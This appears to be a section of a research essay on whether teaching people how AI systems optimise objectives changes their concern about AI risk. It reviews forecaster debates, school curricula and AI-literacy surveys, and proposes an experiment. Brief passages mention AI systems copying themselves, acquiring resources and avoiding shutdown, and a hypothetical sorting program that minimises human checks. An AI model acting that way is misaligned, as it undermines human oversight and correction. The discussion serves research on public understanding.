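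Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each median moved towards the other by a fifth of its starting value, but they remained nearly 20 percentage points apart.

Even these changes had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now thought it more likely that AI would take power without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it, and one gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered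 them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The sceptics' average forecast fell slightly, while their median rose.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. Rosenberg and colleagues report that both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, during the project and in later surveys. Summarising a view to somebody who holds it and can object tests understanding far better than asking "Do you understand?", but the test was imperfect. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the concerned group began the summary of its own position with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, which the sceptics' summary of that position left out.

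The two sides disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Only the second disagreement is about objectives. Their forecasts were closer over a longer period. For severe harm from AI in the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Some sceptics were also concerned, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

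They also differed over what counts as evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted. The sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations, for example if METR or a similar group found before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But learning whether a group had found this would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. The break-in at Hugging Face was a partial demonstration of this sort, so asking the same forecasters again today would show whether the sceptics do respond to demonstrations.

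One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that the concerned side reasons in several steps because anyone who predicts a break with history has no precedent to cite. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but thought an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably weak. The second commenter has a point, but forecasting records are of limited help here, because the average question in the best-known forecasting contest stayed open for 214 days and the question about AI risk runs to 2100.

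The study had only 22 participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly. People with firm public views have more to defend than newcomers at a lecture. Small movement is also common when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scientists who joined such projects said beliefs shifted, 24% said they did not, and 41% said it was complicated. A peer-reviewed version of the forecasters' study appeared as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

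### What a comprehension test would add

An experiment with a control group and a follow-up can show that a text changed people's answers and that the change lasted, but not that the text's reasoning caused it. A reader may raise her estimate because she followed the argument, trusts the author, was reminded of a film, or wants to be helpful, and the data would look the same in each case.

Suppose researchers gave half their participants an explanation of the argument about objectives and the other half a text about music. Everyone would then estimate the risk from AI and predict what an unfamiliar program would do under a badly stated objective. The table shows how the first group's results might compare with the second's.

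| Correct predictions | Estimate of the risk | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More | Higher | Readers learned the argument, and it may have persuaded them |
| More | The same | Readers learned the argument and were not convinced, or already believed the conclusion |
| The same | Higher | Something other than understanding moved them, such as trust, fear or politeness |
| The same | The same | The text failed, or readers already knew the argument |

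The forecasters' debate resembles the second row. The Harvard lecture could belong in the first or the third, and nobody can say which.

Even the first row is ambiguous, because people might have learned the argument but been persuaded by the author's tone. To test this, a third group could read a text of the same length that states the conclusion without the reasons. If that group's estimates rose just as much, the reasons would have added nothing to the persuasion. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest this could happen, since reading a handful of headlines raised people's ratings.

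Researchers could also tell some participants what the author wants. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes randomised experiments on conversations in which a chatbot tries to change a person's opinion. Some participants first saw a general warning about such persuasion, some saw no warning, and in one experiment a third group also learned the chatbot's specific motives. For an essay on AI risk, the equivalent would be a note that the author hopes to raise the reader's estimate of the risk. If, among readers who saw the note, the essay's effect lasted only in those who could apply its argument to a new case, their understanding would probably be the reason.

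## Does teaching how AI systems pursue objectives change acceptance or concern?

We can't tell from the studies so far whether people who learn how AI systems pursue objectives become more worried about AI. Teachers have given lessons on the subject to children as young as nine, but researchers mostly measured what the pupils thought they knew, how well they reasoned about ethics, or how engaged they were. Two other kinds of research offer some guidance. In surveys, people who know more about AI tend to be slightly less afraid of it. In research on climate change, a short explanation of how global warming works made people more likely to accept that it is happening.

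### Lessons and messages

A lesson explains how something works and leaves people to decide what follows, while a message argues for a conclusion. A lesson on the delivery planner would show pupils the three schedules and the score, and let them work out why the program picks 14-hour shifts. A message could use the same example to argue that advanced AI threatens humanity and that governments should act.

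Only a lesson with no warning attached can show how understanding affects acceptance or concern, because people may respond to a warning, or to the person giving it, without following the reasoning. Nearly all the texts and talks in the persuasion experiments included a warning, even those that explained the argument well. Wilson's piece on literal goals, for example, moved from a game of Tetris to a system that resists being turned off.

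The distinction between teaching and persuading isn't perfectly sharp, because a teacher who shows only programs that do harm is also making a case. A fair lesson would include a program that works better as its search improves because its objective covers everything that matters.

### A course on what algorithms are for

The best-known school course on this subject comes from the MIT Media Lab. *An Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Curriculum for Middle School Students* (Payne, 2019) sets out about 13 hours of activities, most of which need no computer. One of its learning goals is for pupils to understand the word "optimization" and recognise that people choose the goals of the systems they build.

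The course opens with a bingo game in which pupils work out what familiar AI systems predict and what data they use. Pupils then write a recipe for the best peanut butter and jelly sandwich and title it without using the word "best". Most choose something like "tastiest". The teacher points out that pupils who included putting the ingredients away were optimising for tidiness, and those who cut the sandwich into shapes were optimising for playfulness. This is a good introduction to the first step of the argument about objectives. One more question would reach the next two steps, because a recipe judged only on tidiness does best if no sandwich is made.

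Next, the pupils list the people who care about the sandwich, such as parents, dentists and grocers. They enter these people as the rows of a grid called an ethical matrix, with values such as health and cost as the columns. They mark who holds which values and choose a goal for the recipe. The grids grow from one row and one column to five of each, and the teacher may ask whether a larger grid makes the choice harder. Filling in the grid gives pupils practice in noticing what an objective leaves out.

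Later in the course, the pupils look for algorithms on YouTube. For each one, they write down what data it uses, what it is designed to learn and what it optimises for. These are some of the answers in the teacher's guide, slightly shortened.

| Feature | What it tries to learn | What it optimises for |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested searches | What you want to see | More videos watched |
| Recommendations | Which videos you may like | Videos clicked, and therefore adverts seen |
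| Comments section | Which comments are most relevant | Comments that keep you on the platform longer |
| Autoplay | Which video you will want next | Videos watched and time on the site |

Separating the last two columns is useful because people who know that an AI system makes predictions often don't ask what the predictions are for. For example, a pupil who writes that YouTube "learns what I like" has filled in only the middle column.

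In the longest activity, which takes about four hours, pupils redesign YouTube. They list ten groups with an interest in its recommendations and two values for each, fill in another matrix, choose a goal, decide what data the algorithm needs, and make a paper model of the new site. *Decoding Design Agendas* (DiPaola, Payne and Breazeal, 2020) presents a similar design activity, in which pupils identify an algorithm's goal and whose interests it serves.

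A paper model never runs, so pupils don't see a well-meant goal go wrong. They could finish the activity believing that harm comes from greedy goals and that decent people can prevent it by choosing better ones. A teacher could correct this by giving each group's goal to another group and asking them to find a way to score highly on it while defeating its purpose. If the goal were minutes of educational video watched, the second group might suggest playing a ten-hour lecture to a sleeping child.

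Some of the course also argues for a conclusion. When the teacher asks what Google's search algorithm is for, the guide's expected answers show that the results "benefit Google first". That may be true, but it is a judgement about a company, and a pupil could learn to say this about every technology firm without understanding optimisation.

### What the pupils learned

In *Kids are surrounded by AI. They should know how it works*, Hao reports that 28 pupils aged 9 to 14 took part in a summer pilot of the course. In her master's thesis, *Can my algorithm be my opinion?* (2020), Payne found that pupils first saw AI as a neutral tool and later thought it could also reflect somebody's opinions. By the end, they could name more of the people a system affects and design systems around those people's values.

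Naming more of the people affected is a kind of understanding relevant to the second step of the argument. But the pupils had practised this for several hours, so it is unclear whether they would do it without a worksheet. Payne's findings also don't cover whether pupils thought AI was more dangerous afterwards, or whether they could predict what a better optimiser would do with the same goal.

Some pupils may have known part of the material already. In Anderson's *MIT developed a course to teach tweens about the ethics of AI*, a pupil asked about the purpose of YouTube's recommendations answers, "To get us to see more ads". Payne comments that children know far more than adults give them credit for. The pupil named the company's aim but not the clicks and minutes watched that the program actually tries to increase, so a test before the course would have to distinguish knowledge of one from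 knowledge of the other.

Hao quotes a ten-year-old who compares AI to a baby or a human brain "because it has to learn". Hao thinks most adults would struggle to define it as well. The child was right about learning but didn't mention what the system learns to achieve. The comparison with a baby may also encourage people to expect an AI system to work out what they mean, as the people who trained virtual dogs did.

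### Later lessons

*AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) compares pupils' survey answers before and after one-day AI workshops at three government schools in New South Wales. There were 205 usable surveys from before the workshops and 163 from afterwards. The pupils learned how AI learns from data and makes predictions, and discussed bias and misinformation. They then studied either safety and false information or careers, depending on their school's timetable.

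Pupils rated their own knowledge higher after the workshop. The effect size, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.3 counts as medium, was 0.45 for general knowledge of AI and 0.40 for understanding how people train it. These ratings measure confidence rather than knowledge. The workshop staff also handed out and collected the surveys, and most pupils would be reluctant to tell them they had learned nothing.

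One set of questions, which asked pupils to tick which of eight products use AI, did have right answers. The share who ticked Netflix rose from 38.5% to 65.6%, and the share who ticked Spotify rose from 60.5% to 76.7%. The shares for calculators and microwaves hardly changed, so the pupils weren't just ticking more boxes. This gain is useful for teaching the argument about objectives, because recommendation systems are among its best everyday examples and many adults don't count them as AI.

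Pupils' attitudes to AI barely changed. They were about as likely as before to expect AI to have a positive effect on society. Their worry about its effect on their future jobs changed slightly (an effect size of 0.11), a result that only just reached statistical significance. Bergh and colleagues asked five questions about attitudes to AI. If the questions were independent and no attitudes had really changed, at least one result would reach that threshold by chance about 23% of the time.

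Bergh and colleagues' results don't show that explaining AI leaves attitudes unchanged. The lesson summaries don't mention objectives or rewards, and none of the attitude questions was about AI escaping human control. The study had no control group, and because the surveys were anonymous, the researchers could compare only the two sets of answers, not track each pupil's change. Thirty-five pupils didn't hand in a second survey, and they may have been the least interested.

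Other courses have been evaluated on outcomes even further from the question. <br>

*A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* (2026) reports that an ethics course received an average rating of 4.65 out of 5 for engaging pupils in making judgements about AI. *Human-in-the-loop semantic learning analytics for assessing moral-value reasoning in university AI ethics* reports an assessment of students' moral reasoning after a five-hour university module on cases such as facial recognition and the misuse of personal data. *AI + Ethics Curricula for Middle School Youth* (Williams, Ali and colleagues, 2022) reports that pupils in online workshops for three later MIT courses became more critical of AI systems as they learned technical and ethical ideas together. A student could do well on any of these measures and still expect a better planning system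 to give drivers shorter shifts, even if shorter shifts were not part of its objective.

MediaSmarts' *How Train Your Algorithm* (2026) is a lesson that explains optimisation directly. The teacher tells pupils that developers train recommendation algorithms on data and optimise them for a particular goal, rather than programming them like ordinary software, and that the algorithms keep testing how well they meet the goal and adjusting to do better. This contradicts the belief, which a third of Americans chose in the 2025 survey, that programmers write the rules for what an AI system produces. Researchers could test the lesson's effect cheaply by surveying half the classes before it and half after.

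### People who know more about AI

Surveys can show whether people who already understand AI worry more or less than others. The largest set of studies on this was about consumers. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) gave people multiple-choice tests on AI and asked about their receptivity, meaning how willing they were to use it. People with lower scores were usually more willing. Most people expect the opposite, and all 36 insurance executives whom the researchers surveyed said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

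The table covers the five studies that report a single overall link between individual people's scores and their receptivity. The last column is calculated from the published test statistics.

| People | Measure of receptivity | Variation that test scores account for |
|---|---|---|
| 234 US undergraduates | Would use AI for written assignments | 5% |
| 401 online participants | Had used AI tools in the past six months | 8% |
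| 1,006 US adults, representative sample | Preferred AI to a human for five tasks | 10% |
| 1,000 online participants | General readiness to adopt AI | 0.5% |
| 1,099 online participants | Preferred AI to a human for 26 tasks | 4% |

These links are modest, and one is tiny. Among the undergraduates, students who answered ten more of the 25 questions correctly scored about half a point lower on a five-point scale of willingness to use AI for assignments.

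Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. They argue that people who don't know how a program could write a funny story without a sense of humour find it magical, feel awe and want to use it, while people who know that it works from patterns in data are less impressed. In two studies, people with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this accounted statistically for part of the link. In the last study, the link also depended on the task. People with lower scores were keener on AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, but less keen on it for tasks such as checking facts.

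The explanation is plausible, but the studies don't prove it. Tully and colleagues measured knowledge but didn't teach it, partly because they think it is hard to change quickly. Careless answers could also produce some of the same results. People who answer carelessly would do badly on a test and give middling answers to everything else, so they would look keener than average on AI for human-like tasks and less keen on it for factual ones. In most of the studies, the researchers removed people who failed simple attention checks, which reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out.

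### Willing to use AI and afraid of it

Receptivity to AI, meaning willingness to use it, is different from accepting the risk argument or being concerned about AI. A manager may rely on a planning program every day while accepting that its objective leaves something out. A novelist may refuse to use a chatbot out of professional pride and still think that talk of extinction is absurd. People decide whether to use a product mainly by what it does for them, and one person's decision has almost no effect on the risk to everyone else.

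In one study, Tully and colleagues asked 1,000 people how much they feared, for example, that AI would turn against humans or make them obsolete. People who scored lower on a test of AI knowledge were more afraid of AI, but also slightly more willing to use it. So the research doesn't support the idea that people who know little about AI are complacent about it.

People who knew more about AI were slightly less afraid of it. Someone who got five more of the 17 questions right was about 0.45 points less afraid on a seven-point scale, and test scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in fear. In Field's survey of experts, by contrast, those who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were more worried. The two results are compatible, because the tests covered general knowledge of AI, while Field asked about ideas that people mostly learn from those who take the risk seriously.

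The questions about fear also mix different dangers. Someone who understands that the delivery planner has no attitude to drivers has good reason to say she doesn't fear AI turning against humans. She could give the lowest possible answer and still accept every step of the argument about objectives. A lesson that removed her fear of hostile machines would lower her concern score, even though she would understand the danger better.

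### General science and global warming

Researchers in other sciences have argued for decades about whether knowledge changes attitudes. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science Knowledge and Attitudes across Cultures*, combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts had slightly more favourable attitudes to science. The link varied little between cultures but considerably between fields of science.

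Ranney and Clark (2016) got a more encouraging result in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*. They found that almost no Americans could explain how global warming works. The explanation is short: sunlight warms the Earth's surface, which gives off infrared energy, and greenhouse gases absorb some of it and slow its escape to space. Teaching people this mechanism for between two and 45 minutes improved their understanding and made both liberals and conservatives more likely to accept that global warming is happening.

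These results are compatible. Learning what greenhouse gases do gives a person a reason to believe in global warming, while learning that electrons are smaller than atoms does not. Tully and colleagues' tests resemble the general surveys because their questions range from where companies use AI to how governments regulate it. The weak link between test scores and fear is therefore little evidence of what would happen if people learned one relevant mechanism.

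Ranney and Clark's success probably extends to the early steps of the argument about objectives. Most people seem to know little about optimisation, so a short lesson can teach them a lot. A person who sees the planner choose schedule C has direct evidence that a better search can make an omission worse. Specialists largely agree on this point, so a teacher can treat acceptance of it as progress.

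The later steps in the argument for AI risk are harder to infer from the mechanism. People who know how greenhouse gases work can easily conclude that more of them will warm the planet, but no one can tell from the planner's choice of schedule whether a future system could gain power or prevent people from correcting it. A reasonable person could understand the mechanism perfectly without changing her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

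Teachers also can't judge a lesson by whether students accept its conclusion when experts disagree about that conclusion. A class that comes to accept global warming is moving towards the scientific consensus. But if a lesson on AI led a class to put the chance of human extinction at 50%, their estimate would be far above the median researcher's in either of the last two AI Impacts surveys, and the lesson might have frightened them more than it taught them.

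Ranney and Clark also found that misleading statistics made people less likely to accept global warming. People's acceptance therefore followed the information they received, even when it was misleading. A plausible but poor explanation, such as "AI does only what its programmers tell it to do", might lower acceptance of AI risk as easily as a good one raises it. A change in acceptance is evidence of understanding only if people can also pass a test on how AI systems pursue objectives.

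### A proposed experiment

The following experiment is a new proposal with invented texts and questions. It would randomly assign people to four groups to separate the effect of a lesson from the effect of an argument. Everyone would read two texts of equal length.

| Group | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson only | How a planning program chooses a schedule | The history of lighthouses |
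| Argument only | The history of tea | Why advanced AI may threaten humanity |
| Both | How a planning program chooses a schedule | Why advanced AI may threaten humanity |
| Neither | The history of tea | The history of lighthouses |

The lesson explains the delivery planner, including the better search and the attempts to repair the score, and adds a case where optimisation works well. It doesn't mention catastrophe. The argument includes all five steps and the conclusion.

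Everyone then answers questions about a recycling plant where a program sets the speed of a conveyor belt to sort as many tonnes a day as possible. Participants predict what happens when the program improves. The right answer is that the belt may run faster even if more glass ends up among the paper. They then learn that the program can send doubtful loads to a human checker, and that each check stops the belt for ten minutes. They should predict that it will send as few loads as it can. This question tests whether they see how a system can avoid correction without wanting anything. The last version identifies people who predict harm from any AI. Its objective counts only correctly sorted tonnes, so the program should not speed up the belt if the extra mistakes outweigh the extra tonnes.

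A study would measure acceptance with a separate question for each step of the argument. To measure concern, it would ask participants how much they worry about AI systems with badly chosen objectives, criminals who use AI, and machines that come to hate people. If the lesson changes concern by improving understanding, it should reduce worry about hateful machines and have little effect on worry about criminals. A rise in all three worries would suggest that the lesson had only made people more uneasy about AI in general.

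The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small but worth knowing about. On a five-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 1, it is equivalent to one person in five moving up by a point. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392 people.

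The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Four groups need about 1,570 people in total. To find out whether the lesson makes the argument more persuasive, researchers would need to compare the argument's effect with and without the lesson. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between those two effects takes twice as many people, or about 780 per group.

A follow-up after a month would require a larger sample. About 65% of the readers in the Slate Star Codex experiment answered its second survey, and at that rate researchers would have to recruit about 600 people per group to keep 392. The effect in that experiment also shrank by about a third over the month. If a difference of 0.2 shrank by the same proportion, to 0.13, researchers would need about 880 people per group at the follow-up and would have to recruit nearly 1,400 per group. The follow-up should use another new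 case, so that nobody can succeed by remembering the recycling plant.

The experiment is harder still to run in schools, because pupils in the same class share a teacher and influence one another. If researchers assign whole classes of 25, and a tenth of the variation in answers lies between classes, each group needs 3.4 times as many pupils, about 1,330, which is more than 50 classes. This is one reason to run the experiment with adults online first.

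### If understanding lowers concern

The researchers should decide in advance to look for a fall in concern as well as a rise. A lesson could reassure people who had feared a conscious enemy, or make the problem look like an ordinary engineering fault that somebody will fix. It could also reduce the awe that Tully and colleagues describe. But people who had thought a mere tool could not do serious harm might become more worried. At the Harvard lecture, concern rose most among newcomers to the subject.

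These changes could cancel out. Suppose 30% of participants fear resentful machines and become one point less worried, while another 30% trust their tools and become one point more worried. The average wouldn't change, even though 60% of participants had become more or less worried. To detect this, researchers would have to ask participants how they picture AI before the lesson, then compare the lesson's effect on people who gave different answers.
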